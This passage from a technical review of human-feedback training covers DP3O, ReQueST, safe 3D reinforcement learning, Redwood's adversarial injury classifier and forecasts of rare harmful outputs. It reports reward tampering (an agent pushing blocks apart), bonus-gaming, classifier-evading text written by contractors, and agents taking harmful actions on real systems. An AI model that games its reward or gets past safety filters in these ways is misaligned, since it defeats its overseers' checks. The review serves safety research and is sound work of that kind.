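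Their method, DP3O, uses the reward model to soften the labels on the stored comparisons, and it needs no new answers or labels. Ordinary DPO treats each label as certain. If the annotator preferred the first answer and the reward model gives it a 70% chance of winning, DP3O can train the policy towards a value between 70% and 100%, such as 85%.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a simulated annotator. They averaged its win rates against the starting policy and against the preferred answers in the dataset:

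| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| DPO in three rounds, with new answers | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O therefore closed about half of the gap, although Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to training in rounds. New answers can't explain that improvement, because DP3O has none, but they might explain the rest of the gap, which would be consistent with Tang and colleagues' results.

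The order changed when the labels were poor. With 30% of labels flipped, DP3O scored 59.6% and training in rounds scored 54.4%. With 45% flipped, DP3O scored 39.9%, while training in rounds fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third. In those rounds, the policy generated new answers, but the reward model that labelled them had been trained only on the original comparisons and then frozen, so each round trained the policy on more of the reward model's mistakes.

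## ReQueST: feedback on imagined behaviour before it happens

In the experiments so far, every label was for behaviour that an agent had already produced, which is too late to prevent dangerous behaviour such as a car leaving the road. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) instead used a model of the environment to generate hypothetical scenes for the user to judge, an approach sketched in the 2018 plan. Two of the plan's authors also worked on this paper. The algorithm is called ReQueST, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization.

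ReQueST assumes a user who can recognise good and unsafe outcomes but whose time is limited. The agent must learn both which outcomes are good and how the environment responds to its actions. After deployment, it may start from situations that never came up in training.

The trolley problem illustrates why made-up scenes can be more useful than recorded ones. Suppose that in every recorded scene, either one of the two tracks is empty or the trolley's current track has fewer people on it than the other. A driver who wants to minimise deaths and a driver who refuses to steer towards anyone would then always make the same choice, so labelling the recorded scenes could not tell them apart. To do that, someone would need to construct just one scene with some people on the side track and more on the current track.

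### How the algorithm works

ReQueST begins by learning a model of the environment, usually called a world model or dynamics model. An agent acts at random, with no user involved, and a model learns from the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. Together with a model of how episodes begin, this gives a probability for any trajectory $\tau$:

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1}\,|\,s_t, a_t)$$

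where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. If the states are images, another network compresses each one into a short list of numbers (32 in the driving task), and a decoder turns predictions back into pictures that a person can watch.

The algorithm constructs a trajectory with this model, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. An ensemble of four neural networks learns to predict the labels, and their average prediction $\bar p$ gives the reward:

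$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} \bar p(c\,|\,s,a,s')\,R_c$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $R_c$ is the value the researchers fixed in advance for label $c$. In the navigation task, good was worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10, so a step that is 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe scores −0.1, which is worse than doing nothing. In the driving task, where "unsafe" meant something closer to "undesirable", good was worth 10 and unsafe only −1, to keep the car from being too cautious. A step with a 90% chance of leaving the road and a 10% chance of reaching new road then scores +0.1.

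After each round of labels, the algorithm retrains the ensemble and constructs new trajectories. When the user is satisfied, the agent starts acting in the real environment by planning. It predicts where different sequences of actions would lead, adds up the predicted rewards, takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

### Four kinds of question

Ideally, the algorithm would ask the question whose answer most improves the agent. Computing that value would mean considering every possible trajectory and the best policy for each possible update of the reward model, which is out of reach for realistic tasks. Reddy and colleagues use four simpler objectives and construct one trajectory for each in every round:

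| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Error it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest uncertainty | $J_u$ = average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_i, \bar p)$ over the steps and the ensemble members $i$ | cases the labels so far leave open |
| Highest predicted reward | $J_+ = \sum \hat R$ over the steps | bad or useless behaviour that scores well |
| Lowest predicted reward | $J_- = -J_+$ | too few examples of danger, or good behaviour that scores badly |
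| Greatest novelty | $J_n$ = average distance from the trajectories already labelled | errors far from all the data |

Like the variance rule in DeepMind's 2026 experiment, $J_u$ measures disagreement among the networks rather than uncertainty about the outcome. The distance in $J_n$ depends on how similar the compressed states are and levels off once two states are far apart.

Searching for high predicted reward can also find errors that all the networks share. ReQueST searches for these errors in the world model first, whereas online training exposes them only after the agent has acted on them. Researchers have applied a related idea to rare failures in text (see the next section).

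Searching for low predicted reward could, in principle, also lead directly to good behaviour that the reward model underrates, provided the world model can generate it. Online feedback hardly ever reaches such behaviour. Reddy and colleagues had a more modest aim for this objective. They wanted to collect enough examples of unsafe states and let the user confirm that they were unsafe.

The same trajectories help the user decide when to stop. If the highest-scoring ones look good, the lowest-scoring ones look bad and the uncertain ones seem ambiguous to the user too, the reward model is probably ready.

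### Realistic questions and informative ones

A search that only maximised these objectives could produce trajectories that make no sense. ReQueST therefore adds a term for how probable the trajectory is:

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

The constant $\lambda$ works similarly to the KL penalty's $\beta$. The larger $\lambda$ is, the higher an improbable trajectory must score on $J$ to be chosen.

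With $\lambda = 0$, the search can put together states that could never follow one another. The user may be unable to tell what a clip shows, or may spend time labelling something that will never happen. At the other extreme, $\lambda = \infty$, the search controls only the actions and the starting state, and the world model fills in everything else. Each clip is then as realistic as the model allows, but it can only show situations the model would reach from that start.

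The best setting differed between tasks. An intermediate value worked best for images of digits, and zero worked best for navigation. In the driving task, only the infinite setting worked well. At zero, the novelty search led to the white void beyond the edge of the map, and even high finite values gave incomprehensible clips until the researchers began each clip from a recorded state and constrained the search further.

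### What the first experiments tested

All three experiments used simulated users, programs that took their labels from a known reward function. Each experiment began with a few labelled demonstrations of mediocre behaviour. The averages are over three runs. In the baselines, the simulated users labelled real trajectories, generated either by an agent optimising the current reward model or by random actions.

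In the digit task, the training environment contained only handwritten digits from 5 to 9, and the test environment contained only digits from 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than the baseline, but the researchers had trained its generative model on all ten digits, so ReQueST could generate images of the missing digits and request labels for them.

The most striking result comes from the navigation task, in which the agent moves around a square that contains a goal and a trap. In training it starts in the corner near the goal, but in the test it starts in the opposite corner and has to get around the trap. ReQueST's reward model detected 100% of unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines detected none, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

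ReQueST also corrected a case of potential reward hacking in this task. The reward model had learned from the demonstrations that going up and to the right was good, and it gave high scores to the area beyond the goal. Early on, the search for high reward produced queries from that area, which the simulated user labelled neutral.

However, this experiment used hand-written rules of motion rather than a learned world model. The researchers set $\lambda$ to zero, and each query consisted of a single jump from the starting corner to any point in the square. A real agent moved at most 0.01 units per step and would have needed at least 142 steps to cross from corner to corner. ReQueST could therefore query any point in the square, while the baselines could query only places their agents went, and those agents had little reason to go near the trap. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they designed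 the task this way. When the test started from the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. The result shows that questions about unvisited places help an agent that will later go there.

The driving task, a video game called Car Racing, did use a learned world model, trained on random driving. ReQueST again beat both baselines, mainly because the baselines' queries were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road. The starting states were the same in training and testing, so the task did not test transfer. ReQueST also beat a version that sampled random actions in the same world model, so choosing the queries helped beyond just being able to imagine them. In the two simpler tasks, random queries also worked but took longer.

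Removing one objective at a time had different effects in each task. Removing the uncertainty objective hurt performance on digits and navigation, and none of the other three was needed for navigation. The low-reward objective mattered most in the driving task, because random driving provides few clear examples of what to avoid. The novelty objective helped with digits at first but later hurt performance, as the supposedly novel images began to look alike. No single objective was essential in every task, which is a reason to keep all four when a task is new.

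### People and a 3D world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent has a first-person view of a simulated arena and must eat three apples by walking up to them. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. One version of the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the agent must not touch two red blocks. The distance between the blocks sets the reward that the environment gives an ordinary learning agent, so pushing them is a form of reward tampering.

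Most of the human work went into the world model. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring and recorded about 15,000 trajectories of up to 15 seconds. They were told to go everywhere, including the edges, without falling off or touching a block. Reward feedback took another ten hours. For each 50-step clip, a contractor used the mouse to draw a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as it got too close to danger. The first 500 clips showed random actions in the world model. Another 200 came from searches that maximised or minimised predicted reward, the only two of the four objectives that Rahtz and colleagues kept.

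In the arena without walls, a conventional reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times first. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes. Training with ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than conventional training, depending on the size of the arena. All of ReQueST's unsafe events were mistakes contractors made while exploring.

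The conventional agent did far worse in the arena with blocks. It pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which fixed its reward at a high value, and barely touched the apples. Only the ReQueST agents could do the task, though they made more safety violations there than at the cliff edge. The setup of the comparison favours ReQueST, because its rewards come from a model that scores predicted images, and moving the blocks would not raise those rewards.

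Drawn curves worked much better than the three labels used in 2019. With those labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. Searching for high reward helps little until the reward model can roughly recognise success.

Several failures remained:

- Predicted images were often blurred. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. Contractors had to give unrecognisable frames a score of zero, and since danger gets the minimum score, a plan that ends in a blur can look better than one that visibly ends near the edge.
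- Because the curves reward being near an apple, the best policy would have been to stand beside one. The researchers added a hand-written bonus for a high predicted reward that suddenly drops, which normally means that the agent has eaten the apple. The agent sometimes earned it by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, over and over.
- The reward model's error on held-out curves said little about how well the agent would perform. The researchers ended up choosing its settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they note would not be an option in the real world.
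- Planning was slow. One episode, about 15 seconds of play, took 15 minutes on 50 machines.

The third of these bears directly on safety. ReQueST is meant to let a developer check an agent before deployment, and in principle the developer could do this by running the agent inside the world model. Rahtz and colleagues found that their world models did not stay coherent for long enough or match the arena closely enough for this.

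### Whether someone has to visit the danger first

ReQueST can learn about unsafe states without visiting them only during the stage when it learns the reward. The world model must first be trained on data, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this data by random exploration may mean entering unsafe states. They suggest that a developer can reuse one world model for many tasks, so exploration need not be repeated for each task, or can train it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead. They did not test either option in their experiments.

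Rahtz and colleagues tested whether a world model could be trained on safe data alone. They discarded every recording in which a contractor had fallen off or touched a block, trained a new world model on the rest, collected new curves and trained new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before in both arenas. A world model therefore does not always need to have learned what an accident looks like. It can be enough for it to show the approach to one, because a person who sees the edge getting close can predict the fall and rate the frame lower, which teaches the agent to keep its distance.

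This works only if danger is visible before it happens. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe grip looks the same as one about to fail. They suggest recording plastic cups being dropped and hoping that the model generalises. Alternatively, the robot might stay so close to highly rated behaviour that it never needs to learn what to avoid. That would have failed in their own arena, because the blocks stood between the agent and the apples.

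The contractors also knew the dangers in advance from their instructions, so they could explore safely and tell which frames to mark down. The experiment therefore shows that people can teach an agent about a known danger without an accident. It offers little evidence about dangers that nobody has foreseen, since explorers would not know to avoid them and a world model trained on careful behaviour might never depict them. The method also needs many people who can already move around safely, which Rahtz and colleagues doubt would be practical for helicopter flight.

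Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical account of how the two sources of error combine. They study a learner with a fixed set of recordings that can ask for comparisons but cannot act. If the comparisons are between recorded trajectories, the shortfall in true reward has an upper limit which, without constants and logarithms, takes the form

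$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}}$$

where $V$ is expected true reward, $\pi^*$ the best policy, $\hat\pi$ the learned one, $N_o$ the number of recorded steps and $N_p$ the number of comparisons. $C_T$ and $C_R$ are coverage coefficients for the world model and the reward model. More feedback shrinks only the second term. Pace and colleagues' own method instead asks about trajectories simulated by the world model, which needs fewer comparisons, but its guarantee still depends on how well the recordings cover the best policy.

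The learner is pessimistic about both the world model and the reward model, and plans for the worst version of each that fits the data. This approach would be a sensible precaution against dangers missing from the recordings, but neither ReQueST experiment used it.

### Comparing imagined drives

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) returned to Car Racing with a real user and changed how the imagined trajectories are generated. ReQueST uses an optimiser to construct them, which took over three minutes for a single 50-step clip in this setup. In the new method, DROPJ, the user drives inside the world model instead. Ten 30-second drives were enough, and the user deliberately left the road in some of them.

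The user then compared pairs of 20-step clips and said whether each was safe. If only one was safe, it won automatically. The training target for the Bradley-Terry formula was 100% for a clip that won on safety and 75% for one that won for another reason, such as covering more road. A score gap of 1.1 points gives 75%, but no finite gap gives 100%, so training keeps pushing the scores of safe and unsafe clips apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. Their proof shows that safety comparisons change the reward model more than other comparisons do when it scores both clips equally, but it doesn't guarantee how the car will drive.

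With 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on comparisons without reasons. It also drove more slowly, and it scored significantly lower than the best of those cars. When a second person labelled the same clips, the car never touched the grass in ten test drives and scored 2,086 on average. An agent trained by conventional reinforcement learning on the true reward scored around 2,800, but it spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

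ReQueST's best model in this comparison took 102 minutes of labelling and another 242 minutes of waiting for clips. The clearest advantage of letting the user drive is the time saved. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed only the source of the clips and kept ReQueST's three labels, the score improved with only borderline significance ($p = 0.06$), and time on the grass did not differ.

The results also show that the method needs accurate labels for unsafe clips. It tolerated random answers to 60% of the comparisons between two safe clips, but broke down when more than about 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. The two annotators stayed well within that limit, contradicting each other on about 2% of the unsafe cases that both had answered. However, they both skipped 172 of 600 pairs, some because the case was ambiguous and some because the world model had produced nonsense.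 A harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, led to more nonsense and more skipped pairs. Skipping protects the reward model from bad labels, but the reward model then gets no feedback where the world model is least reliable.

Kazantzidis and colleagues describe training as completely safe, with zero unsafe states, but they start counting only after the world model has been built. To train that model, they recorded 600 drives in the actual game and left the road on purpose in some, to stand in for past failures or controlled accidents. They recommend including such data, for example from a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers. When the world model was trained on only 25 drives, it could barely depict a turn, yet the car trained with safety reasons did only slightly worse, though with ten drives the car could hardly drive at all.

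### When the imagined world is wrong

Judging imagined behaviour by how well it does the task can make the world model's errors worse. Suppose a world model wrongly lets an agent pass through a wall. The shortcut reaches the goal sooner, so the user may prefer it, and the reward model then learns to favour an impossible move. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking which of two imagined trajectories is more realistic. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each trajectory's total reward with the trajectory's log-probability under the world model, so the answers correct the world model itself.

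In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of moves that the world model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2% when RENEW drew them mostly from places where an ensemble of world models disagreed. The same number drawn from random places raised it to 93.2%. The labels came from a program with access to the true rules, not from people. Learning a world model from comparisons alone took about a million of them to match or beat 1,000 recorded moves. Comparisons may therefore be a practical way to repair a world model, but they are a poor substitute for recordings. People can easily see that a car should not pass through a wall, but they may miss subtler errors, such as a car braking slightly too well on a wet road.

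Small errors also accumulate. If each predicted step had a 99% chance of being right, a 50-step trajectory would be right throughout only 61% of the time. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits, so the feedback distribution problem recurs in the world model. One robotics system in the survey deals with this by feeding the updated policy's behaviour back into the world model. If that behaviour has to happen in the real world first, the system loses part of the benefit of imagined behaviour, which is getting feedback before the agent acts.

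Robotics researchers have also begun to replace human feedback with automated feedback. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), the language model GPT-4o watches a robot's imagined attempts at a task and scores each as a success or a failure. Its instructions include a warning that the video may contain artefacts. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) checks rewards of this kind by pairing each imagined video with a record of the same actions carried out in reality. This check can catch a world model that makes the robot's actions look more successful than they are, but only for actions that someone is willing to let the robot perform.

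## The injury classifier: searching for rare failures in text

Feedback on ordinary behaviour can show that a failure is uncommon, but showing that it is extremely rare takes more labels than people can usually provide. Suppose each output has the same probability $p$ of failing. The chance that $n$ random outputs contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. If $n$ labelled samples show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

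$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no failures in 300 samples rules out failure rates above 1 in 100. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 samples without a failure, or 2,500 hours of labelling at half a minute per sample. A model that failed once per 100,000 queries and answered a billion a day would still fail 10,000 times a day.

Online feedback doesn't solve this problem. In DeepMind's 2026 experiment, for example, the online policies changed after every 64 comparisons, so no single policy produced a large sample. A comparison also records only which of two answers is better, and both may be unacceptable. The alternative is to search for failures deliberately, as in ReQueST, which used imagined trajectories. This is easier with text, because a person can write an example of a failure without needing a world model to generate it.

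### A filter for injuries in stories

The best-documented early attempt is *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Daniel Ziegler had also led the 2019 experiments on text. The paper describes a system built to continue stories without injuring any of the characters. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on fan fiction, received three sentences of a story and proposed the next one. A much smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced a physical injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and tried another.

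The researchers used injury as a stand-in for catastrophe because people without special training can recognise it. They counted every sentence describing an injury that the classifier let through as a catastrophic failure. The classifier is in effect a reward model for a single criterion, although no policy was trained against it.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of a prompt and its continuation. The researchers then went looking for injuries that it missed, in three rounds:

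- Contractors wrote their own snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it was injurious and the score was below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier still accepted, which gave another 12,514.
- Contractors searched again with software that helped them revise a snippet and see how the score changed, adding 4,904 more.

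Other contractors labelled everything, and after each round the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples so far. They removed one ordinary snippet for each example added, so differences between the classifiers cannot be due to a larger training set.

They also set the threshold very low, so the final classifier rejected any sentence it rated as more than 0.18% likely to be injurious. This threw out about a quarter of harmless snippets, but a story generator can always produce another continuation, and the remaining text was hardly any worse. People preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

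### What the search changed

| Measure | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in random snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless random snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

After the retraining, contractors took about twice as long to find a failure. The later classifiers also caught many of the examples that contractors had written to get past the earlier ones. Most examples that got past the final classifier also got past the earlier ones, so the retraining probably didn't create many new weaknesses.

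Performance on random text did not measurably improve. The researchers had 100,033 new snippets labelled, of which 2,447 were injurious, and every classifier missed two or three. For the final classifier, this is about one injury in every 37,000 snippets it accepted. Because the estimate rests on only two failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 300,000. Detecting even a halving of the rate would have taken on the order of a million labelled snippets. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such a reliable classifier. They attribute much of the reliability to the strict threshold, which the first classifier also had.

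A few months later, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the tone of its original blog post had been too positive, and that it regretted the misleading impression this had given. The project had aimed for a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, produced text containing an injury, and it had fallen well short. After the paper came out, a team member spent only about 40 minutes with the search software to write a passage in which a character dies instantly from a gruesome injury. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of being injurious, which was low enough to pass.

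The follow-up also found that the classifier had barely learned from the examples meant to correct it. With an ordinary cut-off of 50% instead of 0.18%, it classified more than 99% of the software-assisted examples in the validation set as harmless, although most examples of this kind were injurious. Redwood Research attributed this to the small size of its models. It also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier recognising features typical of the contractors' examples and giving those examples higher injury scores, without getting better at detecting injuries in other text.

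Two features of the search may have encouraged this. The researchers told contractors to make the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. Many contractors also found a simple tactic and repeated it, since the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set of examples. Redwood Research suggested collecting many small batches and retraining after each, which would have stopped a tactic from working soon after contractors discovered it. The same reasoning supports online feedback, except that here people produce the new behaviour instead of the agent. Because other choices might have worked better, the organisation did not consider the project a proper negative result for adversarial training either.

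### Why a harder search is not a bound on failures

Suppose a classifier misses four injuries per 100,000 snippets, one of a kind that contractors know how to write and three of kinds that never occur to them. If retraining eliminates the first kind, contractors can search for weeks and find nothing, even though the failure rate has only fallen from four to three per 100,000.

The coverage coefficient from the theory of reward models expresses the same point. Let $D(x)$ be the probability that text $x$ comes up in use, and $S(x)$ the probability that the search proposes it. Then

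$$P_D(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \max_x \frac{D(x)}{S(x)}\; P_S(\text{failure})$$

A search that rarely finds failures guarantees a low failure rate in use only if the ratio is small, so the search must propose every text that will come up in use, and reasonably often. Nobody knows this ratio for a group of contractors. If they would never write some text that can come up in use, the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee.

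A search can also stop too early. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested reward models and search-engine models by repeatedly editing a bad text until it outscored a good one. It allowed up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates per round, and found that a smaller search could make a model look more robust than it was.

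Searching is still useful because it can prove that a failure exists, whereas 100,000 clean samples cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 33,000. But a search only produces a list of failures, and a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often they will happen.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

The 3/n rule treats each output as a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), gets more information from each query by measuring how close it came to failure. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and one was Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 plan. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query it refuses 99 times may get a harmful answer the hundredth time. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a random answer shows the behaviour in question. This probability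 can differ greatly between queries even when it is far too small to notice in a single answer.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, so that $Q(1{,}000)$ is roughly the highest value one would expect among 1,000 queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

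for large $n$, with constants $c$ and $k$ that one can estimate from the ten highest values in a small test. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, it will be 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The forecast is then that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even though nobody saw it happen in the test.

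Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each, and the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less work than sampling and reading many answers. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, the figure was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

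A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether at least one query would have a more than 50% chance of eliciting such an answer.

Like the 3/n rule, these forecasts need test queries that resemble those in deployment, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ. The forecasts, but not the rule, also need the trend among the highest values to continue. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but a popular model might receive a million times as many queries as its developer can test. If a failure has a cause that no test query comes near, the ten highest values will probably not reveal it.

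*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how many failures a test can miss by checking only one answer per request. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 of them. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each one 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

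To avoid sampling on this scale, they drew answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and corrected for the alteration afterwards. This is importance sampling, a standard technique in statistics. Each harmful answer $x_i$ counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model is to write it:

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

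Here $p$ is the original model, $q$ the altered copy, $k$ the number of answers, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If 50 of 500 answers from the altered copy are harmful, and the original is a thousand times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of this size, while the 3/n rule would require 30,000 clean samples to rule out a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and it can miss a kind of harm that the altered copy seldom produces. It also estimates the probability for only one query at a time, and harmless-looking changes in wording could shift that probability by several orders of magnitude.

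In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare outputs without access to the model's internals. They break a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If a tenth of prompts lead to long answers, a tenth of those to very long ones and a tenth of those to extreme ones, the extreme answers have a probability of 1 in 1,000, but each step needs only a modest sample. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models write far too much. The estimates varied considerably with the choice of prompt distribution, so Eshra and colleagues recommend them for comparing models under fixed conditions and warn against treating them as failure rates in actual use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (May 2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that forecasts of its worst behaviour become more accurate.

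A rare failure by a language-model agent can have consequences outside the conversation. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents being tested had taken harmful actions on real systems in July.

### Training reward models on failures found on purpose

Forecasts help a developer decide whether a model is ready, but they don't fix its failures. To do that, researchers have returned to the injury project's approach, using a trained model instead of contractors to search for failures. Ziegler and colleagues had tried to train a language model to do this in 2022, without success.

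In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) find such failures in reward models. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy to write answers that the target reward model rates above average and a second reward model rates very low. When the two models disagree this strongly, the answer is probably bad and the target is probably wrong. They then pair each such answer with an ordinary one, record the ordinary one as better without human labelling, and retrain the target on these pairs.

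They tried the search on three leading reward models and had people and two language models check the results. The percentages show how often the judge agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer:

| Target reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
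| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Some of the failures were crude. One of these reward models gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. The 24% figure may be low because the same answers also fooled the judge, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

Online feedback during ordinary training would have been slow to expose such errors. In a simulation with a known true reward, the researchers trained a policy against the reward model for three times as long as was useful. Only 1% to 3% of its answers were clear failures, with an above-average score from the reward model but a very low true reward, compared with at least 93% for the deliberate search. The over-optimised policy often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

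Adding about 1,000 of the new pairs to the original comparisons worked best. Adding more made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the examples resembled one another. After two rounds of searching and retraining, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one, and the reward model's score on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The best policy in the simulation was only a little better than before, so the main benefit was that training could go on longer without reward hacking. The whole procedure took 672 hours of processor time instead of 224.

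The search eventually stopped succeeding, which is the same kind of evidence as the contractors' longer search times and has the same weakness. The policy finds only errors on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any answer that both wrongly rate highly, as Bukharin and colleagues note. Disagreement was also informative only in extreme cases. Its correlation with true quality was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among answers from the search. Since no person checks the labels, an excellent but unusual answer could also be marked as bad, which is the usual risk of pessimism about unfamiliar answers.

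Online feedback also rarely exposes the opposite error, a good answer with a low score. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) search for both kinds in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. To find underrated answers, they start from a policy that writes answers of the preferred kind and steer it towards those that the reward model scores low. To find overrated answers, they start from a policy trained on flipped preferences and steer it towards answers that the reward model scores high. They do this for only 5% of the training pairs, keep the cases that the reward model ranks in the wrong order, and retrain it with the order corrected. On two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, the retrained reward models were generally more robust to altered test answers and about as accurate as before on unaltered ones. The method depends on each starting policy reliably writing the intended kind of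 answer, which the researchers checked with other language models. They do not claim that it solves reward hacking in general.

The injury project left open whether such repairs carry over to failures nobody searched for, and the newer evidence is not encouraging. Tamber and colleagues trained scoring models against one kind of manipulated text and tested them on others, and found that this training often did not protect against the other kinds. Training against several kinds together worked better, sometimes even better than dedicated training against the kind being tested, and reward models trained this way led to less reward hacking. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of good and reward-hacked answers, sorted into 13 patterns, and found severe failures on some patterns. Its remedy, which needs no retraining, uses a small set of such pairs to locate the reward model's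 internal features associated with selected patterns, and makes the final score less sensitive to them. In both studies, the researchers had to know the kinds of failure in advance to build the test.

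## Human critiques as training data: with a reward model and without one

Almost all the feedback in the experiments so far took the form of a choice, a label or a number. An ordinary comment can also tell a model which part of an answer is wrong, why it is wrong and how far the lesson extends. Suppose that a customer asks a shop whether she can return a coat that she bought 40 days ago and no longer likes. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, or at any time if the item is faulty. A model drafts two replies:

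- Reply A: "I'm sorry the coat didn't work out. You can return it within 60 days for a full refund."
- Reply B: "No. Returns close after 30 days."

An annotator who can only choose will probably pick B. This choice carries at most one bit of information and is consistent with several lessons: short replies are better, refusals are better, apologies are bad, or the limit is 30 days. A reward model needs many more comparisons to tell these apart. An annotator who can write might say, "A gives the wrong limit. It's 30 days unless the item is faulty. The apology was fine." This comment identifies the error, gives the rule with its exception, and rules out the lesson that apologies are bad.

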